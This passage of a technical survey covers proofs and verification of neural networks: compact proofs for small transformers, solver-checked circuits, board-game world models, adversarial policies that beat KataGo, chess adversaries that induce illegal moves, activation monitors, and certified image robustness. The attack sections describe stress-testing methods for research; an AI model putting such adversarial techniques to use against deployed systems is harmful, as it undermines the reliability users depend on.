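It does rely on three other conditions: a finite set of inputs, a uniform distribution (every sequence counts equally) and a known right answer for each input. The first two are partly a matter of convenience. Gross and colleagues point out that the program could weight some regions of the input space more than others and could handle certain infinite input sets. But the bound may be poor if the sequences met in use are far from uniformly distributed. The sub-cubic programs, for instance, count a sequence as wrong if its two largest numbers are too close together. For someone who uses the model mainly to compare nearly equal numbers, the matching-domain assumption would fail and a proved accuracy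 of 70% would be of little use.

The known right answer is harder to do without, because it lets us state the property to be proved. The same method could in principle prove any property that has a formal specification, but most of what people want from a language model has none.

Like Reluplex, the programs calculate with rounded numbers, but the mathematical argument is about exact ones. Gross and colleagues leave accounting for this difference to future work.

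### Modular addition and rearrangements

The model that picks the largest number has no layer of ReLU units, although most networks have one. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with 512 such units that adds two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so 50 + 20 gives 11. There are only 59² = 3,481 inputs, and earlier researchers had described the ReLU layer by running it on all of them. Yip and colleagues wanted to explain how the layer produces its output.

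The model represents numbers as angles on a circle, at a few different frequencies k. Before the ReLU layer, it has the angle k(a + b)/2 for the inputs a and b, and it needs the full angle k(a + b). Yip and colleagues found that the units jointly approximate this integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer c equals a + b modulo 59. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle, at its own value of φ, to an estimate of the area under the curve.

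This explanation gives an error bound that can be computed without running the model. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the width of each rectangle limits how far it can be from the curve. Adding up these limits takes time proportional to the number of units and gives a single bound for all inputs. For the four main frequencies, the bound is 48% to 70% of the typical size of the integral, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. Most of the gap arises because errors from rectangles that are too high partly cancel errors from those that are too low, and Yip and colleagues do not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. Their result bounds the error of the ReLU layer, not the share of sums that the whole model gets right.

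Compact proofs can also help decide between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 small networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Given any of the 14,400 pairs of the 120 possible rearrangements, the network has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as carrying out both. One earlier team had described such networks as multiplying matrices that represent the rearrangements, while another had described units that respond identically to whole families of rearrangements, known as cosets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, regard the two accounts as inconsistent and argue from this case that the field needs systematic ways to compare explanations.

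Wu and colleagues looked for structure that both teams had missed, and turned their own explanation into a proof as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. Its symmetry makes the lead the same for all 14,400 pairs, so a single run is enough.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the difference between the idealised network's scores and the real network's scores.
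4. Count every pair for which the lead is greater than this limit. The real network must answer those pairs correctly.

Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time that brute force took. Proofs based on the coset explanation guaranteed only 0% for every network, and those based on the new explanation also guaranteed only 0% for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected that half and found that many of the networks did work differently from the new explanation, for example because some of the expected units were missing.

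A high bound is therefore strong evidence that an explanation is right, but a low bound is weaker evidence against it, because researchers have to decide how to translate the explanation into a proof and may get a lower bound than the explanation could support. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this could have happened with the coset explanation, which describes something real about the units.

### Circuits that a solver can check

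The proofs so far cover a model's entire task. Proofs can also cover a circuit, a small set of connections inside a model that handles one narrow task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to search for circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) groups this work with compact proofs and notes that both still operate on small models.

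Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, applies a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples to logical formulas, to circuits that choose a closing quotation mark or bracket. The solver checks four properties over a fixed list of inputs:

- The circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
- Details that should not matter, such as the text between the quotation marks, do not change the choice.
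- Each connection is necessary for at least one input.
- Small changes to the activations just before the output do not change the choice.

In a model with about 8,000 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) and 128 inputs per task, both circuits passed all four checks. The same approach was less successful on a model the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, each doing the same job as the single attention layer in the four-number model. Somani looked for small circuits that worked on one set of prompts, then tested them on new ones. One bracket circuit got every prompt in the first set right but only 247 of 256 new ones, and a later circuit got 255 of 256. A third got all 512 new prompts right, but it kept all 144 heads and so explained very little.

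Somani therefore replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs that select tokens by identity and position, and left out the normalisation steps, which are hard to encode for a solver. Somani trained only the programs' weights further. The final circuit has three connections, and all four properties hold for 1,280 prompts. The check took 67 seconds.

This proof applies to the rebuilt model and to a choice between a single and a double quotation mark. A counterexample exists outside the list of prompts. The full model can also do the task in other ways, since it still gets 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right without the two attention heads that Somani replaced. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check whether its answers are right. The solver is most useful for the last property, which covers infinitely many small changes. Somani gets coverage by listing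 the prompts, and expressibility by asking a question with only two possible answers.

### Proofs from sparse features

All these proofs require a person to work out an explanation for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explores a more automatic method that uses a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes the activations at many layers with one shared list of features. The experiments use a crosscoder with 1,536 features and a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories.

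The proof would start from the features and follow the error of their description through the model, one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error in the layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3, the first error is 0.1 and every layer adds another 0.1, the limit on the error grows to 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 and 12.1 over the next four layers, even if the real error stays small. Gross and colleagues met the same problem of worst-case accumulation in a single layer.

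Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same unit at once. The proof treats each unit as if only its strongest feature mattered, but in an ordinary crosscoder that feature accounts for only 30% of the unit's total input from features. A penalty during training raises this share to 60% with almost no loss in the quality of the description. This makes the features easier to reason about, but the bound, though informative for a single layer of ReLU-type units, is still vacuous for the whole model. The proof also does not yet fully treat attention and normalisation.

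Even a tight bound of this kind would be narrower than the theorem about four numbers. It would limit the model's average error in predicting text from a fixed dataset of stories, but would guarantee nothing about stories outside it. The proof can be stated because the dataset is finite and each next word in it is known.

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might estimate typical behavior instead of proving worst-case bounds. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for feed-forward networks with random weights, estimating their average output without running them on sample inputs. Trained networks remain an open problem because their weights contain structure that such an estimate would have to identify. Inputs such as text, which come as a collection of examples and not from a known formula, also remain an open problem.

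Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that also funded the work on four numbers, have published *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases for this line of research. Its models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes the goal of estimating a model's error without samples, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Hilton reports that this can be surprisingly difficult, even for models with only dozens or hundreds of parameters.

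## Board-game models, where the rules are exact

The four-number sequences in the previous section were few enough to list. Board-game positions are also factored, since each consists of separate squares with known contents, but there are far too many to list. Multiplying together the number of possible contents of each square gives an upper limit on the number of positions. The actual number is somewhat lower because the rules exclude many combinations.

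| Game | Squares or points | Possible contents of each | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 64 | 3 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Chess | 64 | 13 | 2 × 10⁷¹ |
| Go | 361 | 3 | 2 × 10¹⁷² |

A computer that checked a million positions per second would need about 10¹⁷ years to check every position in Othello. But a short program can work out which moves are legal in any single position, so researchers can compare a network's output, and what they find inside the network, with an exact answer.

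### Recovering the board from a list of moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves determines the board, but working it out requires replaying the game and tracking every change.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on only such lists. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and its task is to predict the next token. Nobody gave it the rules, the board or which squares are neighbours. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on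 the roughly 140,000 available championship games made illegal predictions in 5.17% of cases. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data. The resulting model's error rate was still only 0.02% on games it could not have seen.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares. A probe with one layer of ReLU units misclassified 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same type of probe misclassified about 25% or more, so it could not have computed the board state on its own.

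Linear probes failed because they were trained to predict whether a disc was black or white, and they worked well once later researchers trained them to predict whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports an accuracy of 99.4%. A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player to move and which colour that player has, and no weighted sum of these two facts gives the right colour in all four cases. A network can therefore represent the same board using different variables from those in the rule book.

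A successful probe shows that the activations contain the board state, but the model might not use it. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activations partway through the model's calculation until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is evidence that the model uses this information, at least in some situations.

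### Scoring sparse features against the board

A probe can find only the facts that someone has trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features, doesn't need those facts specified in advance, but this makes it hard to know whether its features are the right ones. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used board games to check SAE features against known facts about the board. They studied Othello-GPT and a chess model of the same design. The chess model learned from the written moves of 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. For each model, they trained more than 500 SAEs with 4,096 or 8,192 features each.

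For chess, the answer key consists of 64 × 12 = 768 facts, such as "there is a white knight on f3". For Othello it has 64 × 2 = 128. Karvonen and colleagues turn each feature into a yes/no detector, which is on when the feature's strength exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. They rate a detector by its F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the detector's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. Two scores for the whole SAE follow from this:

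- The coverage score takes the F1 of the best single feature for each fact and averages it over all facts. (It has nothing to do with the coverage assumption, which concerns the inputs.)
- The board reconstruction score uses all the features together. A set of 1,000 games shows which facts each feature indicates with a precision of at least 95%. On 1,000 other games, a fact counts as predicted whenever any of its features is on, and the F1 score measures how well the predicted board matches the real one.

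Suppose one feature is on exactly when a white knight is on f3 and a white pawn is on e4, and 40% of the positions with that knight also have the pawn. As a detector of the knight, the feature has 100% precision and 40% recall, so its F1 is 0.57. If a second feature detects the knight in the other 60%, its F1 is 0.75. The coverage score for the knight is then 0.75, although the two features together identify every position with the knight. Karvonen and colleagues found many features of this kind, which is why reconstruction scores are higher than coverage scores for trained models.

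| Score | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The comparison with untrained models shows that the SAEs depend on something the trained models have learned. The probes recover more about the board from the activations than the SAEs do, though the size of this gap is less certain. An appendix to the paper lists lower best scores for the chess board, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. For Othello, the gap may be smaller than it looks. Cao and colleagues, who reused the benchmark, point out that its Othello coverage score cannot exceed 0.667, because it divides by 192 facts but leaves out the 64 about empty squares. If this also applies to the 0.52 in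 the table, the average over the remaining 128 facts is 0.78.

The scores also depend on which facts about the board are tested. Karvonen and colleagues leave out chess pieces that are still on their starting squares, because anyone who knows how far a game has progressed can guess where most of them are. When they included these pieces, the reconstruction score for an SAE on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, rose from 0.01 to 0.52.

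The same problem affects some of the separately scored strategic facts. The table gives F1 scores for the linear probe and coverage scores for the best SAE.

| Fact about the player to move or the position | Linear probe | SAE, trained model | SAE, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| A capture "en passant" is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
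| The player attacks two major pieces at once (a fork) | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece cannot move without exposing its king (a pin) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.96 for the queen is poor evidence that the model has learned anything about queens, because an SAE on a model with random weights scores almost as high. For forks and pins, even the probe scores poorly. The model may not represent them at all, or may represent them in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

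An answer key can reveal differences that other measures miss. SAEs with 8,192 features did better than those with 4,096 on both board scores, but looked no better by the usual measures: how few features are active, and how well the model performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. Karvonen and colleagues also used the key to test a new training method. The usual penalty is four times as large for a feature of strength 4 as for one of strength 1. The new method gradually changes the penalty to the sum of each feature's strength raised to the power 0.2, which reduces this ratio to 1.3. The penalty then depends mostly on how many features are active, as intended. SAEs trained this way scored about as well as a rival type that needs 50% more computation each time it runs.

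However, the researchers chose these facts in advance from their knowledge of the games. A feature for something that matters to the model but isn't on their list doesn't raise the score. A high score therefore shows that an SAE has found the concepts the researchers expected. No complete list of the model's concepts exists even for chess, and for ordinary language there isn't even a partial list of this kind.

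### Illegal moves from models that know the board

Because the rules define exactly which moves are legal, researchers can search for inputs on which a model breaks them. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models on six collections of games, using four training methods. The models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves in 99.75% to 99.98% of test positions.

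Each model then played Black against an adversary, a program designed to make it play an illegal move. On each turn, the adversary picked the legal move after which the model assigned the highest probability to some illegal reply. It played 1,000 games against each model, each continuing from a different ten-move opening. Every model trained on random games made an illegal move in at least 97% of these games.

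The standard model trained on 16 million human games seemed much safer, failing in about 39% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this model tends to play good moves, which keep the game close to the positions in its training data. When they replaced the openings with 30 random legal moves by each player, the failure rate rose to 86%. Many of the models also became extremely unreliable once a game exceeded 150 moves, the maximum length in training. The rules of chess are the same after move 150, so these models had learned something other than the rules.

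The board was still readable from the activations. Balogh and Jelasity tried a second adversary, which chose the moves that most degraded a linear probe's reading of the board. Of the illegal moves it caused in models trained on the largest collections, 81% to 98% were illegal even on the board the probe decoded. Changing the activations in the ways that would most affect the probe's reading also had almost no effect on the predicted move. So in most of these models, the board the probe finds does not seem to determine the move. This does not necessarily contradict the Othello-GPT experiment, because Li and colleagues studied a different model and changed activations in several layers, while Balogh and Jelasity examined only the last one.

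Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT play 1,000 games against itself, with each move sampled from the model's probabilities. It made at least one illegal move in 11.5% of the games. Because a game has nearly 60 moves, this corresponds to an error rate of only about 0.2% per move.

They also tested whether the activations reveal an illegal move. A probe trained on labelled examples gave an illegal move a higher score than a legal one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Activations tend to change less than usual after an illegal move, and using this signal without labels gave 68%. Measuring the change in SAE features instead raised this to 75% with the best of eight SAE types. A monitor with this accuracy would miss many violations and raise many false alarms. Othello doesn't need a monitor, because replaying the game shows whether a move was legal, but having that exact answer lets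 researchers measure how much a monitor misses.

### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

Go has simple rules, a fully visible board and a clear goal, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tests whether such a program can still fail badly by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, the number of positions explored before each move.

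Wang and colleagues trained adversaries by playing them against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to its weights. Training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After a simple fix stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

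Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until just before the capture, often until one move before.

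| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it has learned to exploit one mistake that KataGo makes, and people can learn to do the same. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

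Nearby positions can deserve opposite evaluations, so local robustness would be the wrong property to check here. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25 and differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. Further training against the attack changed the same parts. These results suggest where the fault is but do not explain why KataGo misjudges rings.

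### Three defences and new attackers

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, also had to define robustness without a useful measure of distance between positions. They wanted a program that makes no losing mistakes a human would avoid, takes a lot of compute to attack, and can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer. The first goal is inexact, even though the rules of Go are exact, because it depends on human judgement. Requiring the program never to lose from a winning position would be exact, but it would demand perfect play, which is out of reach.

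Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already adopted the first, starting a small share of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. In the second, an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board through small local windows, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the result for December 2023 with more search as 27%.

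| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

A different attacker achieved the higher figure for May 2024, so it does not mean that KataGo had become weaker. Each win rate depends on both the attacker's skill and the quality of the defence, so a low rate cannot prove that a program is safe.

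The defences had some effect. The May 2023 version of KataGo was almost immune to the original ring attacker, which won none of 50 games against it at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues had to train the attacker further before it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. After the nine rounds, the defender beat all of the earlier adversaries, and one newly trained attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little computation. Finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

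One of their attackers also found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, which revived a group KataGo had all but captured. The attacker was trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo and won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but it did less well against deeper search.

It is still unknown whether the 2026 versions of KataGo have these weaknesses. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one (강 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He won the second game with a two-stone head start (천 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). Such a win is evidence about KataGo's ordinary playing strength, but little evidence about how it would fare against a newly trained adversary.

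A person can describe the ring attack in a sentence, teach a beginner to avoid it and write a program that recognises a ring on the board. But the ring can vary in size, shape, position and the stones inside it, and defenders that had trained on some of these variations still lost to others. Exact rules let researchers state the property and check any one game or feature against it, but they aren't enough to show that the property holds for every ring. That would take an argument that covers all rings at once, like the one that lets a few pure sequences stand for all the others in the four-number model.

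## Image classifiers under small pixel changes

No set of rules determines what a photograph shows in the way that the rules of Go determine which moves are legal. A formula over pixel values for "contains a pedestrian" would have to include people in dark or light coats, near or far, upright or crouching behind a parked van, and exclude statues and posters. Moving a person one pixel to the left can change thousands of these values.

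Researchers who verify vision networks have therefore settled on local robustness, which needs only a labelled image and no definition of a pedestrian. For an image x₀ with the label c, the property usually has this form:

If every colour value of x is within ε of the corresponding value in x₀, then class c scores higher at x than every other class.

Colour values run from 0 to 1, and most image files store them at 256 levels, so researchers give the radius ε as a multiple of 1/255. A radius of 2/255 lets every value move up or down by up to two levels, which people hardly notice. But an attacker can choose all these changes together, and a well-chosen combination often changes the label an ordinary network assigns. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call local robustness the most widely studied property in the field.

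The robustness property assumes that images with similar pixel values show the same thing, which holds only for small radii. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and each can change by up to 0.5, every image can be turned into the same uniformly grey picture. No network can then be robust around both a cat and a dog, because it would have to give the grey picture both labels.

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness at the chosen radius. For a new photograph, a verifier can prove that the label stays the same within that radius, but not that the label is correct.

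### Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

Abstract interpretation pushes the whole box of images around x₀ through the network at once. The two-ReLU network from the section on ACAS Xu shows how the main versions differ:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1

The exact range of y is 0 to 2, and the goal is again to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. Both sums in the example lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU returns between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This method takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it does not account for both sums containing the same x₁ and x₂.

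Zonotopes keep track of shared inputs. Each value becomes a fixed number plus multiples of terms e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Here x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so the two sums are e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. A ReLU bends, which such a formula cannot express, so the method replaces it with a sloping band that contains the bend. For a sum z between −2 and 2, the band is 0.5z + 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is a new term for the unknown position within the band. Adding the two units gives

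y = e₁ + 1 + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄

The e₂ terms have cancelled, and y lies between −1 and 3.

Linear bounds use separate lines above and below each ReLU. If the sum z entering a unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any λ between 0 and 1

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is 0.5z + 1. Adding the upper lines of the two units gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. For the lower limit, λ = 1 gives y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. Using λ = 0 instead gives y ≥ 0, the exact minimum.

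| Method | Proved range of y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 |
| Linear bounds | 0 to 3 |
| Exact | 0 to 2 |

Two research groups developed linear bounds of this kind, called CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019). In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's weight, until only the original inputs remain. A later version, α-CROWN, optimizes every λ by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks.

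CROWN's advantage over interval arithmetic grows with depth, because each layer of interval arithmetic widens ranges that are already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this when they split CROWN's work between two graphics processors and had to use intervals for some intermediate steps. The bounds hardly changed for a digit classifier with two layers, but they moved by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. All the bounds were still sound, but a bound that is off by several hundred is unlikely to prove anything about the scores of ten digits.

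### Branch and bound

Linear bounds alone can't prove that y stays below 2.5, since they stop at 3. Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting a ReLU into its two cases and calculating new bounds for each:

1. Suppose the first ReLU is off. It contributes 0, so y ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which is at most 2. This case is finished.
2. Suppose the first ReLU is on. It contributes x₁ + x₂, so y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3. This case needs another split.
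3. If the second ReLU is also on, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
4. If the second ReLU is off, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.

Splitting both units gives the exact maximum of 2, and the search checks only three final cases instead of four. In a large network, good bounds let the search end most branches early.

Each split also adds a constraint that can tighten the bounds. In a branch where a unit is off, its sum z is at most 0, so −βz is at least 0 for any positive β. Adding this term to an upper bound on y keeps the bound valid, and a suitable β can lower the bound's maximum over the box. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the multipliers β together with the slopes λ. Because the calculation consists of matrix multiplications, a graphics processor can work on thousands of branches at once.

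The verifier could also split the inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that this suits control tasks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. Images have too many inputs for this, so image verifiers split the ReLUs instead. Only units whose sum can be either positive or negative within the box need splitting. There are few such units when the radius is small, so a network with millions of parameters can be easy to verify around an image at one radius but infeasible to verify at four times that radius.

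Memory is another constraint. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about four gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two processors, which reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. But during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights.

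### What the bounds cannot express

Some of the looseness comes from the method rather than the choice of network. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for some datasets of three points on a line, no ReLU network of any size can both classify the points and be completely verified with intervals. On some simple datasets, networks with one hidden layer cannot meet even a weaker requirement, although a classical theorem shows that one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function.

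Zonotopes and linear bounds can do more, but they also have limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies all the commonly used methods that enclose each ReLU in a convex shape. For functions of one variable, the more precise methods can exactly analyse networks for a larger class of functions, and sometimes exponentially more networks for the same function. With several variables, even the most precise method that treats units one at a time cannot exactly analyse any network for some functions that are convex, non-decreasing and piecewise linear, such as the maximum of two numbers.

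These theorems concern exact analysis without splitting. Branch and bound can still find the exact answer, and a slightly loose bound is often enough to prove that the label stays the same, so the theorems do not establish how much accuracy a provable network must lose. Baader and colleagues describe the accuracy gap between provable and ordinary networks as wide and poorly understood.

### What training for verifiability costs

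Ordinary training does nothing to keep bounds tight, so verifiers often fail on the resulting networks. Certified training includes the bounds in the training objective. One current method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of two errors:

(1 − α) × error on the strongest attack found + α × worst error that the interval bounds allow

The first error encourages real robustness, and the second encourages robustness that a verifier can prove. A larger α makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate. (This α is unrelated to the one in α-CROWN.)

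Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, lists results for six networks trained this way. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
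|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary networks label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A network trained for a radius of 8/255 labels only 57% of unaltered images correctly, and a carmaker would be unlikely to accept that many errors in exchange for a guarantee about the rest. At 2/255 the drop in accuracy is smaller but still substantial.

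The certified accuracies in the first two rows also depend on how many images the verifier can finish checking. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many of its images. If all the unfinished cases were robust, the true figure would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the other one. The wide network could therefore be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

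### Competition results by input dimension

VNN-COMP gives each tool 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and subtracts 150 for a wrong answer. The tool α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. The table compares its results in the two years, using figures from Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. "Solved" includes proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
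|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | 100% | 100% |

The VGG-16 benchmark in the last row has only 18 properties, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 colour values. When only one pixel varies, the set X has very few dimensions, whatever the size of the photograph. The last row therefore doesn't show that large images are no obstacle.

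The percentages also depend on how the proposers chose the properties. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that plain CROWN could already prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average. The traffic-sign networks have a high share of solved cases, but in both years every solved case was a counterexample. No tool proved any of these networks robust around any of the test images, at radii from 1 to 15 colour steps.

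The vision transformers are harder to verify than their size suggests. They have about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the TinyImageNet network, but their attention layers multiply varying quantities together, and linear bounds enclose these products less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. The proposers also discarded the easy proofs and the images for which an attack succeeded.

The rise from 64.5% to 80.0% on CIFAR-100 probably reflects better tools, but perhaps also easier test images, which the organisers redraw each year. Another tool, NeuralSAT, increased its share from 56% to 68.5%, although the organisers' reports list the same version for both competitions. If the listed version is correct, the 2026 images were somewhat easier.

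A tool called Vibecheck finished a close second in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It lost no points for wrong answers and slightly outperformed α,β-CROWN on TinyImageNet, with 89.0%.

Rapid development makes it more important to check the verifiers themselves. In most cases nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2025, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradict each other on at least 19 properties. NNV received no penalties under the strictest reading of the counterexamples, but 19 once the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, while no other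 tool reported more than 123. No one produced a counterexample, but ACT received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks, so its result needs an independent check.

The competition tests soundness directly by including artificial networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

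### Randomized smoothing

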